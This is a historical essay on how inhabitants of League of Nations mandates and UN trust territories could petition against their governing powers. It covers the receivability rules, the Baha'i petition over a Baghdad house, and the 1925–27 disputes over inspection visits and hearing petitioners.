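# Petitions and Visiting Missions: How Inhabitants of Mandates and Trust Territories Could Contest Their Trustees

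## Who supervised the mandates and trust territories, and for whom?

From 1920 to 1994, a small group of states governed, under international supervision, territories that they said they held in trust for the inhabitants. The League of Nations, founded by the victors of the First World War, supervised the first of these territories, called mandates. After the Second World War, the United Nations took over most of them as trust territories, which it supervised until the last one, Palau in the western Pacific, became independent. The UN body in charge, the Trusteeship Council, suspended its work a month later, on 1 November 1994, according to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council* page.

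The governing states, or trustees, made the laws and ran the administration. The inhabitants could complain about the trustees to the supervising body by written petition. Under the UN, they could also speak to that body in person and meet its visiting missions. The effect of a complaint depended a good deal on who received it.

### Article 22 and the mandates

When the peace conference met in Paris in 1919, Allied armies already occupied Germany's colonies and the Arab lands of the Ottoman Empire. Some Allied governments wanted to annex what they held, although Allied statesmen had declared against annexation. Jan Smuts, the South African general and politician, had published a compromise in December 1918, under which the League of Nations would keep ultimate authority and appoint a single state to govern each territory for it under a written charter. P. M. Anker, an official of the League's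 Mandates Section, quotes the plan in the League's *The Mandates System* (1945). Smuts wanted the League to reserve a "right of appeal to it from the territory or people affected" in cases of gross breach. He was thinking only of Eastern Europe and the Near East, and he called the people of the German colonies "barbarians" who could not govern themselves. US President Woodrow Wilson took up the scheme and extended it to those colonies. It became Article 22 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, which contains no right of appeal and does not mention petitions.

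Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant applied to peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves". Their well-being and development formed "a sacred trust of civilisation", and "advanced nations" were to exercise tutelage over them on the League's behalf. Anker compares a state with this role, known as a mandatory power, to a guardian in civil law, who must act in the ward's interest, may not profit from the ward's property and gives up the post when the ward comes of age.

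The inhabitants had little say in which power governed them. The Supreme Council of the Allied Powers, not the League, assigned the mandates in 1919 and 1920. Article 22 made the inhabitants' wishes "a principal consideration" in the choice only for the former Ottoman communities. The mandates were also meant to benefit other League members as well as the inhabitants. In Central Africa, for instance, the mandatory power had to secure equal trading opportunities for those members.

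Officials sorted the mandates into three classes:

- In the A mandates, in the Middle East, the League provisionally recognised the population as an independent nation that needed advice and assistance for a time.
- In the B mandates, in tropical Africa, the mandatory power governed directly, subject to conditions such as a ban on the slave trade.
- It could run a C mandate, in South West Africa or the Pacific, under its own laws as an integral portion of its own territory.

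In every class it owed the League Council an annual report.

### Experts who advised, governments that decided

The Permanent Mandates Commission read those reports. It met in Geneva and held thirty-seven sessions between 1921 and 1939. It had nine members at first and ten from 1927, all appointed by the Council for personal merit. They could not hold any office that made them directly dependent on their governments, and a majority had to come from states without mandates.

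That last safeguard was weaker than it sounds. The members who debated a Palestinian petition in 1925 included an Italian, a Dutchman, a Spaniard and a Portuguese, whose countries held no mandates but did have colonies.

In August 1920 the Council had to decide whether its role was only to check that a mandatory power stayed within its legal limits, or also to ask whether the power had governed well. It chose the broader role, so the Commission could take up anything from public finance to schooling. The Commission described its task as one of "supervision and of co-operation", and conceded that the two were hard to do at once. A body that only supervised would want to inspect the territories, while one that only helped would keep its criticism to itself.

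The Commission's powers were much narrower than its remit. It could not bind a mandatory power or even address a recommendation to one directly. Its conclusions became final only when the League Council approved them, and the main mandatory powers sat on the Council. The Covenant gave permanent seats to the principal Allied powers and added four other states, at first Belgium, Brazil, Spain and Greece. Because the United States never joined, the permanent members were Britain, France, Italy and Japan. Britain, France, Japan and Belgium all held mandates, so mandatory powers made up half of the first eight members.

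Two further rules, read together, allowed the smaller mandatory powers to block decisions about their own territories. Article 4 of the Covenant let a League member without a Council seat sit as a member while the Council discussed a matter specially affecting that state's interests. Article 5 required every member represented at the meeting to agree to decisions of substance.

Open clashes between the Council and the Commission seem to have been uncommon. Anker reports that the Council usually agreed with the Commission, passed on its observations and asked the mandatory power to act on them. The Council may have deferred to the Commission's experts, or the experts may have asked only for what the Council would accept.

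Accounts differ on whether this supervision improved life in the territories. Seán Lester, the League's acting head, wrote in his preface to Anker's study that the inhabitants had "obtained certain rights and safeguards". The historian Susan Pedersen, who studied all fourteen mandates, is more sceptical. In *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), a Toynbee Prize Foundation interview about her research, she concludes that the mandatory powers did not as a rule govern mandates differently from colonies, or better. The change she finds is that some questions of colonial government became matters for international argument. Her judgement deserves more weight because she had worked through the League's archives, while Lester was defending his own institution.

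### From mandates to trust territories

By 1945 Iraq, Syria and Lebanon had left the mandate system, and twelve territories were still under mandate, according to the United Nations yearbook. Under Chapter XII of the United Nations Charter, a territory came under trusteeship only through an agreement among "the states directly concerned", including the existing mandatory power. The people of the territory were not a party to the agreement. Each agreement named an administering authority, the UN's term for the governing state.

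The General Assembly approved the first eight trusteeship agreements on 13 December 1946, as the UN Trusteeship Council's *Report to the General Assembly* (1947) records. The Security Council approved a ninth in April 1947, for the Pacific islands that the United States had taken from Japan. The islands were a "strategic" territory, which the Charter placed under the Security Council instead of the Assembly. Agreements for Nauru and Somaliland brought the total to eleven.

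| Territory | Mandatory power (class) | Administering authority |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Britain (A) | None: mandate ended in 1932 |
| Syria and Lebanon | France (A) | None: independent by 1945 |
| Palestine and Transjordan | Britain (A) | None: never under trusteeship |
| Cameroons, British part | Britain (B) | Britain |
| Cameroons, French part | France (B) | France |
| Togoland, British part | Britain (B) | Britain |
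| Togoland, French part | France (B) | France |
| Tanganyika | Britain (B) | Britain |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium (B) | Belgium |
| South West Africa | South Africa (C) | None: never under trusteeship |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand (C) | New Zealand |
| New Guinea | Australia (C) | Australia |
| Nauru | Britain, Australia and New Zealand (C) | The same three |
| Pacific islands north of the equator | Japan (C) | United States |
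| Somaliland | Not a mandate | Italy |

Apart from Somaliland and the islands lost by Japan, every trust territory kept the ruler it had under the League, but the stated purpose of that rule changed. Article 22 of the League Covenant referred to well-being and development, and only implied eventual self-rule through the words "not yet". Article 76 of the Charter named "self-government or independence" as the goal, according to each territory's circumstances and "the freely expressed wishes of the peoples concerned". The Charter set no date, but petitioners could now judge a trustee against a declared political aim as well as a duty of decent treatment.

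### The Trusteeship Council and Article 87

The new supervisor was a council of states. Chapter XIII of the United Nations Charter gave a seat to every state that administered a trust territory and to every permanent member of the Security Council that did not. The General Assembly then elected enough other members to make the numbers of administering and non-administering states equal. Each member had one vote, and decisions required a majority of those present and voting. An administering authority therefore lost the veto that the League's unanimity rule had given it, though it still voted on its own territory.

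The Trusteeship Council was meant to be split equally between states that administered trust territories and states that did not, but attendance was not always equal. Ten states were entitled to attend the first session in March 1947, five from each group, but the Soviet Union named no delegate, so the administering states outnumbered the others by five to four. When the United States became an administering member that July, the Assembly had to elect two more states to restore the balance, according to an official account at the National Library of New Zealand. The Soviet Union also stayed away from the second session. It did so because it considered the acceptance of the first eight agreements unconstitutional, according to another extract at the National Library of New Zealand.

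By the late 1950s, the Trusteeship Council had seven members that administered trust territories and seven that did not, including the elected members Burma, Haiti and India. If all fourteen voted, a motion that every administering state opposed could at best tie, which was not enough to pass it. Critics of a trustee therefore had to persuade at least one other administering state to vote with them or not vote at all.

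Article 87 sets out the Council's main powers. The Council may "consider reports submitted by the administering authority", "accept petitions and examine them in consultation ..." that authority, and "provide for periodic visits" to the territories at times agreed with the authority. Article 22 had listed only the annual report, though the League did take petitions under rules that its Council adopted in 1923. The trustee was involved in all three Article 87 procedures, since it wrote the reports, commented on the petitions and agreed the dates of the visits. Still, petitions came from someone other than the trustee, and visits let the supervisor see the territories for itself.

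The League's experts were more independent than the Trusteeship Council's delegates but had less formal power. The experts sat as individuals, and nobody could openly instruct them, but their advice had no force until a council of governments adopted it. The Trusteeship Council's members were governments, so their delegates spoke for national policy, including on colonial rule. The Council could vote to adopt a criticism as a recommendation over the trustee's objection, but Article 87 gave it no power to order the trustee to comply.

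Neither body gave the inhabitants a seat. *Article 86*, a United Nations study of the Council's membership in the late 1950s, mentions inhabitants only as petitioners or as members of the trustee's delegation. New Zealand brought three Samoans to one session, and Italy brought a Somali minister to another. In 1959 the Nauru Local Government Council asked a visiting mission whether one of its members might join the Australian delegation whenever the Trusteeship Council discussed a mission's report on Nauru. Australia, which would still have done the voting, replied that it had no objection in principle and would bear the idea in mind.

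### Access, hearing, finding, redress

According to Anker, petitions served both to let people state grievances and "secure redress for any wrongs done them" and to give the Commission information. A supervisor may learn a great deal from a petition that does nothing for its author.

Access means the complaint reaches the supervisor. A hearing means the supervisor considers the complaint and lets the complainant present the case and respond to the trustee's reply, ideally in person. A finding is a reasoned statement of whether the complaint is justified. Redress is compensation or a change in the trustee's conduct that addresses the complaint.

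UN practice in 1955 and 1956 shows that petitioners could have some of the four without the others. The United Nations' *Article 87*, a study of how the Council used its powers, counts fourteen requests to speak over four sessions, of which the Council granted six and refused eight. The eight petitioners who were refused could still write, so they had access but no hearing in person. For written petitions, the responsible committee usually drafted a resolution that drew the petitioner's attention to the observations of the administering authority, then added recommendations where it saw a need. A petitioner whose resolution contained no recommendations had received a reply, in the form of the trustee's answer passed on by the Council, but not a finding.

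Redress was the only thing that neither supervisor could provide by its own decision, because the trustee ran the territory. The trustee could still grant it without an order or even a finding from the supervisor. Pedersen gives an example from Hong Kong, an ordinary British colony, where the League had taken up child slavery. British officials introduced legislation partly for propaganda and partly to keep the League from interfering further. She could establish that motive only by reading the British and League files side by side. Unless someone has done the same for a petition, a reform that followed it may have had another cause.

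## How did a written petition reach the League, and what could it achieve?

The League Council established the right to petition, which the Covenant had left out, in rules of procedure adopted on 31 January 1923. William Rappard, director of the Mandates Section of the League's Secretariat, had pressed for it with the help of humanitarian campaigners, while French and other colonial administrators protested. According to *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face*, The Nation's review of Pedersen's *The Guardians*, written petitions were a fallback, used because the mandatory powers had refused to let the Permanent Mandates Commission inspect their territories.

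Inhabitants had to send their petitions through the government that ruled them, even though most petitioners were complaining about that government.

### Two routes to Geneva

Anker describes the procedure in his study for the League of Nations. An inhabitant of a mandated territory gave the petition to the mandatory power, which had to forward it to the League and could add comments. The Commission then decided whether the petition was receivable, meaning it met the formal conditions for examination. If it was, one member, the rapporteur, studied it alongside the mandatory power's comments and drafted a conclusion. The Commission discussed the draft and sent its conclusion to the Council as advice.

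The rapporteur depended heavily on the government for facts. In October 1933 Pierre Orts, the Belgian member, was handling six petitions from Syrian towns about a disturbance in Latakia, which had begun when a child's rubber ball hit a soldier. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-Fourth Session* (1933) record that he asked the French representative whether anyone had held an inquiry or punished the culprits. The representative did not know and promised to find out. Orts could not ask the petitioners the same question, because the League did not allow them a hearing.

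Petitions from outside the territory, such as those from exiles, foreign associations and companies, went instead to the Commission's Chairman, who considered their contents and the authority and disinterestedness of the petitioners. If he thought a petition deserved attention, he sent it to the mandatory power for its observations. If he thought it trivial, he only reported it to the Commission.

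The definition of an inhabitant therefore mattered, and it was not obvious. An inventory of League files headed *Petitions procedure* lists a 1928 file on the subject. For a political exile, the definition would have determined whether his letter had to go first to officials of the government he opposed.

The Chairman's report on rejected petitions in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931) shows how he used his discretion. He did not forward two letters from Syrian nationalists about the constitution that France had just issued for Syria and Lebanon. The letters were meant to inform a report that the Commission was preparing, but they arrived as the session was ending, too late for France to reply. He set aside a telegram from Cairo against the same constitution and the dissolution of the Syrian Constituent Assembly because it protested only "in general terms". A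 Frenchman named Houbron wanted £1,000 in gold that the authorities in Damascus had collected as a fine for an outrage of which he was the only victim. His claim was outside the Commission's competence because he had been in Syria as a soldier of the mandatory power.

### What the Commission would not examine

Anker lists four grounds, "amongst others", on which the League of Nations treated a petition as non-receivable:

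- The complaint was incompatible with the Covenant or with the mandate.
- The petition was anonymous.
- It covered the same ground as a recent petition and added no important new information.
- It raised a dispute that the courts could decide, or appealed against a decision that a properly constituted court had regularly pronounced.

Petitions were not receivable if their object was incompatible with the Covenant and the mandate, which excluded the largest political questions. In February 1931 a congress of Syrian-Arab independence associations wrote from Buenos Aires to protest against the French mandate and propose its own programme for the Arab lands. The Chairman rejected the petition on this ground. Petitioners could complain about how a trustee governed but could not contest the trusteeship itself. The Nation points out that this also prevented them from challenging the assumption that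 the inhabitants could not govern themselves, and that the Commission dismissed a petition in which some 8,000 Samoans asked for freedom from New Zealand's rule.

The restriction went further for Palestinian Arabs because the Palestine mandate contained Britain's promise of a Jewish national home, so an objection to that policy was an objection to the mandate. Even a petition about the form of government failed. When the Palestine Arab Congress telegraphed in June 1928, the Commission replied that it was not its place to recommend any particular form and that the choice belonged to the mandatory power alone (League of Nations, *Minutes of the Fourteenth Session*, 1928).

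Under the first route, the ban on anonymous petitions meant that anyone who complained about local officials had to give those officials a signed copy, although the ban looks like a reasonable safeguard against invented complaints. The rule on repetition was also a problem for people suffering from a continuing abuse, who might have nothing new to report.

The rule about courts could block a legal dispute both before and after judgment. If a court could still hear the case, the petitioner had to go there, and once a court had ruled, the Commission treated a petition as an appeal and did not accept it. The first restriction affected the British Oil Development Company, which petitioned three times in 1929 and 1930 about Iraq's petroleum resources. The Commission asked whether any court could take the case, and Britain answered in June 1931 that the ordinary Iraqi courts could, if the company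 could show a cause of action. But part of the company's claim against the Iraqi government concerned the constitution, and the proper court for that part could sit only if the King summoned it with his ministers' agreement. On the advice of Rappard, by then a member, the Commission declared that it was not competent.

### Petitions that never arrived

The procedure for inhabitants' petitions worked only if the mandatory power passed them on. On 20 June 1927 the Commission's Italian Chairman, the Marquis Theodoli, stated that certain petitions from inhabitants of mandated territories were not being allowed to reach the League's Secretariat. In December a member of the British Parliament asked for an assurance that this charge did not apply to British territories.

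The reply, in Hansard (1927), the record of parliamentary debates, gave the assurance but qualified it. Since Theodoli's statement, one case had come to light in which the authorities in a British mandated territory had refused to forward a petition because, they reasoned, it complained about a foreign government over events that predated the mandate. London told them to forward it, and the petition went to the League.

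It was for the Commission to decide whether the complaint fell within its remit, but the local authorities decided this themselves, without the Commission's knowledge. They may have been right, since a complaint about a foreign government's conduct before the mandate began probably was outside that remit. The British government was willing to correct its officials once it found out. It is much harder to establish how often officials elsewhere withheld petitions, and whether anyone overruled them, because a petition that nobody forwarded left no trace in Geneva. The Nation goes further than the British admission and concludes that complaints often failed to arrive.

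In November 1929, the Commission considered a time limit for forwarding petitions, according to the index to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Sixteenth Session* (1929). A time limit could deal with delay, but it would not have helped with a petition that the Commission did not know existed.

Officials could also discourage people from petitioning. In 1928 the Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society, a London campaign group, objected that an official circular in Western Samoa gave a misleading account of the right to petition.

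### One petition in ten

The Middle Eastern mandates of Iraq, Syria and Lebanon, and Palestine produced 84 per cent of petitions, according to The Nation, leaving 16 per cent for the eleven mandates in Africa and the Pacific. At a single session in 1933, the Commission had before it twenty-two petitions on the political organisation of Syria and Lebanon alone. Petitioning rewarded organisation and contacts, so these shares are not a measure of grievance. The Middle Eastern mandates had political groups that learned to lobby in Geneva. The most skilful was the Zionist Organization under Chaim Weizmann, whose influence Arab nationalists felt they could never match.

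Pedersen reports that the Commission upheld about 10 per cent of the petitions that reached Geneva. The share of all complaints that succeeded must have been lower, because some never reached Geneva. The figure also does not measure how often petitioners obtained redress.

The session of October and November 1928 illustrates what happened to the rest. A Mr Nicolas claimed Iraqi nationality, and the Commission found his complaint against Britain unfounded because he had neither been born in Iraq nor lived there on the relevant date. It told a land and mining company in South West Africa that its claim was outside the Commission's competence. In response to Zionist and rabbinical petitions about an incident at the Wailing Wall in Jerusalem, the Commission expressed regret and hoped that Britain would bring the two sides to an agreement. Of these petitioners, only Mr Nicolas received a clear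 answer on the merits.

Even an unsuccessful petition could become public. The Commission published its discussions and often printed the petition with the government's reply. It recommended that copies of petitions it did not print stay in the League's library, where anyone interested could read them.

### A house in Baghdad

At the same session the Commission did uphold a petition, in unusually strong terms, and its members then spent five years trying to get action on it.

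The petitioners were Baha'is, a small religious minority in Iraq. Baha'u'llah, the founder of their faith, had lived for eleven years in a group of Baghdad houses that his followers regarded as sacred. He later acquired the houses but kept his ownership secret, because the community had hostile neighbours and little protection. When British rule began, the Baha'is felt safe enough to repair the houses for open worship. The quarter was largely Shia, and a campaign began to remove the Baha'is.

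A Shia religious judge applied to a Baghdad court to have the occupants evicted. While the case was pending, King Faisal ordered them out because he feared a riot if the Shias lost. The court rejected the application, but the government refused to return the keys. Eventually the Baghdad Court of Appeal awarded the houses to the Shia claimants, over the dissent of its British president.

The National Spiritual Assembly of the Baha'is of Iraq petitioned the League on 11 September 1928. Britain forwarded the petition on 17 October, with its own comments and those of the Iraqi government. The Commission agreed on its conclusions on 12 November, two months after the Assembly petitioned.

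Orts was the rapporteur, and his report is in the League of Nations minutes for that session. The rule against appeals from a court should have stopped him, but he got round it by citing the British comments. In these, the British called the King's action "illegal" and the appeal judgment contrary to law. They also strongly suspected that politics had influenced the judges, and concluded that the new owners had "no conceivable claim" to the property. Orts regarded this evidence as decisive. He argued that the rule assumed courts in mandated territories were impartial, and that the mandatory power itself had shown this assumption to be wrong here.

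He was more cautious about religious freedom. The houses had not been places of worship and nobody had stopped the Baha'is from practising their faith, so he would not affirm a clear violation. But he did find a "serious denial of justice", for which he held the Iraqi authorities directly responsible. He added that it had happened because Britain had loosened its control over Iraq, and he doubted that Britain's efforts to remedy it had fully met its obligations to the League.

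Orts attributed the dispute to religious fanaticism. Cooper-Davies (2025), in *The House of Bahá'u'lláh and the Struggle for Religious Visibility*, gives the colonial order a larger role in shaping the persecution of Baha'is in Iraq. The Commission was not well placed to reach such a conclusion because it supervised that order.

The members then argued over what to ask for. An early draft would have had Britain "compel" Iraq to act. Lord Lugard, a former British colonial governor, preferred to warn Iraq that a country capable of such an injustice would probably not qualify for membership of the League, which Iraq badly wanted. His French colleague Merlin objected that this would turn the League into a blackmailer. Rappard proposed asking for the property back. The Chairman thought it better to leave Iraq free to find another solution, such as giving the Baha'is other property. The published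 conclusion asked Britain to "make representations" to Iraq "with a view to the immediate redress" of the injustice, but did not mention returning the houses.

The Council endorsed the Commission's opinion on 4 March 1929. Iraq offered money, which the Baha'is refused. That November, the British representative told the Commission that the Baha'is had considered sending a second petition but dropped the idea after talking to the British High Commissioner and his advisers. He said all the parties had agreed that another petition would not be in the Baha'is' best interests. The League of Nations minutes show that the Spanish member, Palacios, was not satisfied with this account and wanted the injustice removed without delay.

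In August 1930 a committee that the Iraqi government had set up concluded that the government could not reopen the question of who owned the houses, because the courts had ruled on it. The committee proposed that the government instead buy the houses compulsorily for a public purpose, perhaps as a dispensary for women and children set in a garden. It recommended taking the neighbouring houses as well, so that the purchase would look like ordinary town planning and not provoke the Shias.

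The Baha'is accepted this in principle. Orts criticised it in June 1931, pointing out that the compensation would go to the people who had gained from a biased judgment. If the Baha'is were satisfied, he said, "they were not difficult to satisfy". Sir Francis Humphrys, the British High Commissioner, answered that Iraq had no higher court, so handing the houses back would itself have been illegal. In the same discussion, which the League printed in its minutes, Rappard noted that the Iraqi Parliament had not yet voted the money.

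Members of the Commission had cited the case when they questioned whether Iraq's courts would treat minorities fairly after independence, but the petition did not change the outcome. The mandate ended, and Iraq joined the League as an independent state on 3 October 1932. When the Commission examined Britain's last report a year later, Orts observed that the Council's recommendations had produced no result by the time the mandate expired. The Chairman had heard that King Faisal had given his word of honour to carry out the plan, but the King had since died. His foreign minister had repeated the promise.

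Rappard told the British representative, Captain Holt, that Iraq had contracted a "moral debt" which the Commission could no longer claim. Holt replied that the duty of collecting it had passed to another body. Rappard knew of no such body, and he later told his colleagues that no international tribunal was dealing with the matter. A draft report to the Council stated that Iraq had not yet made reparation to the Baha'is. According to the League of Nations minutes, the version that the Commission adopted omitted that sentence and only referred the Council to the pages on which members had discussed the case.

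The community never recovered the property, according to *Bayt i ‘Aẓam* on Bahaipedia, a wiki about the Baha'i faith. The Bahá'í World News Service's *Sacred site in Baghdad destroyed* (2013) reported the house's destruction in June of that year, in circumstances that were still unclear.

### Did the filter do what the League claimed?

Anker defends the procedure on two grounds. The League had to consider the "peculiarly delicate position" of mandatory powers, whose authority it did not want to weaken. It also wanted to discourage slander, so it distinguished between petitions sent by credible sources and those sent out of ill will.

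The second argument has some merit, because a body that published its proceedings could spread a false accusation widely. In 1933 Orts complained that some petitions were futile or served only to advertise the petitioners, and a subcommittee proposed that rapporteurs should dismiss trivial petitions in a brief written note. Still, slander does not seem to have been the usual reason for rejection. The Chairman rejected the five Syrian communications he turned away in 1931 on grounds of timing, vagueness, lack of competence and incompatibility with the mandate, and accused none of them of falsehood or malice. This is only one list, but it suggests that the screening removed political opposition at least as readily as it removed lies.

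The Baghdad case provides some support for asking the mandatory power to comment. Without the British memorandum, Orts would have had a signed complaint from an unpopular minority, a final judgment against it and a rule that barred him from going further. The government's comments made the petition receivable and did much to prove its claims.

That support is limited, though, because the petition's main targets were Iraqi judges, ministers and a king, and Britain had already taken the petitioners' side. A petitioner who accused the mandatory power's own officials could hardly expect them to supply the decisive evidence. By Orts's reasoning, that petitioner would also have struggled to escape the rule about courts, since Orts based his exception on what the mandatory power had admitted.

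The League's first argument, about authority, is a reason to let a government answer a complaint, but not to make inhabitants submit the complaint through that government. An inhabitant could have posted one copy to Geneva and given another to the local administration, and the Commission could have waited for the government's reply before discussing the petition. The Commission already did much the same with outsiders' petitions that the Chairman thought worth pursuing. Because the Council required inhabitants to petition through the mandatory power, officials could withhold petitions, and by December 1927 Britain had admitted that officials in one of its territories had done so.

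## Why did the League refuse to hear petitioners or inspect their territories?

Members of the Permanent Mandates Commission doubted that they could judge every complaint just by reading the petition and the government's answer. They raised the problem with the League Council in 1925, over a possible visit to Palestine, and in 1926, over whether petitioners could speak to them. The procedure stayed the same both times. All the mandatory powers opposed hearings, and the most important of them sat on the Council.

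### A proposed visit to Palestine

In 1920, at the first session of the League Assembly, Haiti's delegate proposed that each mandatory power send a yearly "mission of control" to its territories. The members would come as far as possible from that power's parliament, and would question the inhabitants and report to the Council. The historian Arnold Toynbee went further and proposed international inspectors who would answer only to the Commission. Anker's League of Nations study mentions both proposals, neither of which the League adopted.

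The Executive Committee of the Palestine Arab Congress made the matter urgent with a petition dated 12 April 1925. It complained about concessions for electricity, salt and land, the lack of elected government, police methods, Jewish immigration, a drainage scheme and the closure of a Muslim cemetery. The petitioners suggested that the Commission come and see for itself. Palacios, the rapporteur, found the official explanations inadequate and proposed that the Commission consider a visit, at a time to be agreed with the Council.

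Five of his colleagues set out their positions, which Anker's League of Nations study quotes at length:

- Theodoli, the Italian Chairman, was the warmest. He thought the Commission could ask the Council to send a commission to any mandated territory about which the ordinary sources told it too little. Visits would benefit the mandatory power and the population too, although the practical side needed discussion.
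- Freire d'Andrade, the Portuguese member, made a legal argument. The Council had just sent commissioners to Greece and Bulgaria, which were not under mandate, so it had all the more right to send them to a country that was.
- Van Rees, the Dutch Vice-Chairman, agreed in theory that a right of inquiry would strengthen the system. But he feared that an inquiry into one complaint would spread to the government's whole policy and damage its prestige, especially in a disturbed country. He also warned against expecting too much from the results.
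- Rappard, the Swiss member, had been to Palestine, and the trip had "entirely changed his point of view". He wanted other members to go. He opposed a formal proposal from the Commission because it would provoke "an explosion of feeling".
- Lugard, the British member, called the idea "quite impracticable". The Commission would become a court of inquiry with the mandatory power as defendant, and too few members could make the journey. An inquiry might be suitable for a specific matter such as a disputed frontier or a punitive action, but then the Council should choose the investigators.

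Only one of the five, Van Rees, questioned whether a visit would teach the Commission much, and Rappard's experience suggested that it would. The main obstacle to visits was their effect on the mandatory power's prestige.

In October 1925 the Commission postponed its decision, as Rappard had proposed. It doubted that it could make an adequate recommendation from written documents alone, even with a British representative to explain them, and it expected further petitions from the same people. Östen Undén, the Swedish representative who reported to the Council on mandates, addressed this doubt in his report of 2 December, *Permanent Mandates Commission* (League of Nations, 1925). He acknowledged that the Commission worked under "certain limitations", but he was sure that the Council would ask only for the Commission's best judgement based on the information it had. The Council adopted his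 report a week later without ruling on whether the Commission could ever inspect a territory.

Palacios still took this as a ruling. In his June 1926 report, reproduced in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Ninth Session* (1926), he concluded that the Council's resolution appeared to exclude any other means of information. By then the Arab committee had petitioned again, repeating its request for a visit and complaining about the lack of representative government. The British observations dealt only with the complaint about representative government.

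The Commission therefore had to decide the case from Geneva, which made it hard to settle disputed facts, such as those about land at Kabbara. The Arab committee alleged that the government had leased land there to a Jewish association although the state did not own all of it, and had reached no agreement with the 75 families concerned. Britain replied that it had excluded from the lease all land to which it recognised Arab settlers' rights, and had come to terms with the other people affected. Palacios found the two accounts "very contradictory and somewhat confused", but the Commission had no one on the spot to question the families.

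Instead, the Commission questioned Lieutenant-Colonel Symes, the Chief Secretary of the Palestine administration, and adopted its conclusions on 25 June 1926. It noted "with satisfaction" his explanation of the arrangements at Kabbara, which may have been right, but no petitioner was present to dispute it. It also found that the complaints about the police no longer had any foundation, although Britain had conceded that impartial investigation had confirmed the allegations in one or two cases. According to the League of Nations minutes, the Commission gave the petitioners some support on the concessions, for which it wanted the fullest publicity and definite rules in future.

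### The request for hearings

Syrians had meanwhile tried to put their case in person. Early in 1926 the Commission held an extraordinary session in Rome to examine France's report on the unrest in Syria. A Syrian delegation was there and demanded to be heard. Hansard (1926) records the account that the Colonial Under-Secretary, a former member of the Commission, gave the House of Commons that December. The Commission told the Syrians that its rules did not allow a hearing, and one or two members then saw them privately. The Commission as a whole felt it had to regularise the position and decided to ask the Council for instructions.

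The Commission did so in its report on the June session. It wrote that experience had shown it sometimes could not form a definite opinion on whether a petition was well founded, and that in those cases "it might appear indispensable to allow the petitioners to be heard". It would make no firm recommendation until it knew the Council's views. British ministers later insisted that the Commission had only asked a question. That was literally true, but the word "indispensable" showed what many of its members thought.

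France had reason to be wary of letting petitioners testify. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service, reported that in 1926 members of the Commission accused Henri de Jouvenel, the French High Commissioner in Syria, of refusing to negotiate with Druze rebels who wanted peace. They also accused his administration of censoring the critical report the Commission had drawn up in Rome. A Syrian witness could have challenged de Jouvenel's account of both matters.

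The Council took up the Commission's report in September 1926. It was also considering a new questionnaire for the annual reports, which had 230 questions by critics' count, and the dispute over it became entangled with the one over hearings. Austen Chamberlain and Aristide Briand, the British and French foreign ministers, accused the Commission of exceeding its powers and behaving as though it governed the territories itself. Count Ishii of Japan and Émile Vandervelde of Belgium, whose countries also held mandates, urged great caution over complaints against mandatory powers.

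Undén and Van Rees answered by quoting the Covenant, the mandates and the treaties. Chamberlain and Briand then praised the Commission's work, but Van Rees was not satisfied and warned that such criticism might make that work impossible. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the Council settled the clash the next day by asking the mandatory powers for their opinions. These were the governments that petitioners were complaining about. When the League delegate Fridtjof Nansen introduced a resolution on the controversy in an Assembly committee, de Jouvenel spoke emphatically against the Commission's proposals, according to another report by the agency.

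All the mandatory powers replied that they opposed hearings, though they had not all reached that view separately. The New Zealand Herald's *Mandates Commission* (1926) reported that the British Foreign Office consulted Australia, New Zealand and South Africa before it answered. New Zealand then said it agreed entirely with the British reply, and South Africa said it agreed "unreservedly".

In December the Dutch foreign minister, now the Council's rapporteur on the question, had the decision postponed until March. On 7 March 1927 the Council saw no reason to change a procedure that, in the words of the Wairarapa Age's *League Mandates* (1927), "satisfied all the mandatory powers". In May the British government reported the decision to Parliament in a single sentence, recorded in Hansard (1927).

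The rapporteur allowed that the Council might decide on an exceptional procedure if the usual means could not supply the necessary information in a particular case. The Council had therefore declined to authorise hearings without denying that it had the power to do so. That power became a legal issue again in December 1955, when the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a committee on South West Africa could hear petitioners. The Court's *Admissibility of Hearings of Petitioners by the Committee on South-West Africa* (1956) covers, among other points, the League Council's competence to regulate supervision.

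### Would a hearing have made the Commission a court?

The mandatory powers argued that a hearing would set the petitioner and the government against each other and make the Commission look like a court of law, which they considered contrary to the nature of the mandate system. Hilton Young, the member for Norwich, developed this argument in the Commons debate of 14 December 1926, saying that the petitioner would be the prosecutor and the government that ruled him might be found guilty.

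Captain Benn, the member for Leith, who had opened the debate, was not troubled by the comparison and himself called the Commission a court whose task was to see that a trust was faithfully carried out. Sir Robert Hamilton, another critic of the government, thought the judicial problem lay in the Council, where a mandatory power could be "both judge and counsel in its own cause". He feared that two powers with something to hide would agree to protect each other, so he wanted the Commission, which he called the one disinterested body, to receive more information. In the House of Lords, Lord Parmoor, a former Labour minister, made much the same criticism of the Council, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency.

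Young's comparison with a prosecution also exaggerated the powers of the Commission, which could only advise. The Commission already weighed written accusations against written defences, as it did in the Kabbara case. A hearing would have let the petitioner answer the defence.

### Authority, intrigue and practice at home

The governments argued that a mandatory power needed authority to do its job, and that hearings would weaken that authority. Young argued that the inhabitants, most of whom he described as "backward peoples", would not grasp a fine division of powers between Geneva and the local government, and would regard whoever heard complaints against the governor as the real sovereign. The Colonial Under-Secretary worried instead that the officials who ran the territories would lose their sense of responsibility if people thought that all power lay in Geneva.

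Hamilton replied that Young was knocking down "a bogey which he himself has set up", because nobody had proposed to divide executive power. That was a fair legal answer, but it did not quite address Young's point about appearances. Still, Young gave the House no example of a government that had lost control of a territory because someone complained about it abroad. His nearest parallel was the commissaries who accompanied the generals of the first French Republic. By his own account in Hansard, they did good work while they advised and warned, and caused disaster only when they interfered in the campaigns. The Commission was asking to listen to people, which was well short of running a territory. Young also accepted that it should go on receiving written petitions, although these too allowed subjects to accuse their rulers before an outside body.

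The risk of intrigue was a more serious objection. The powers warned that hearings would attract people "more desirous of promoting disorder than of remedying defects". Young imagined a hostile state sending paid agents into a rival's territories to organize petitions, until the rival had to answer accusations from all over the world. A hearing in Geneva would certainly have given an agitator a better platform than a letter did.

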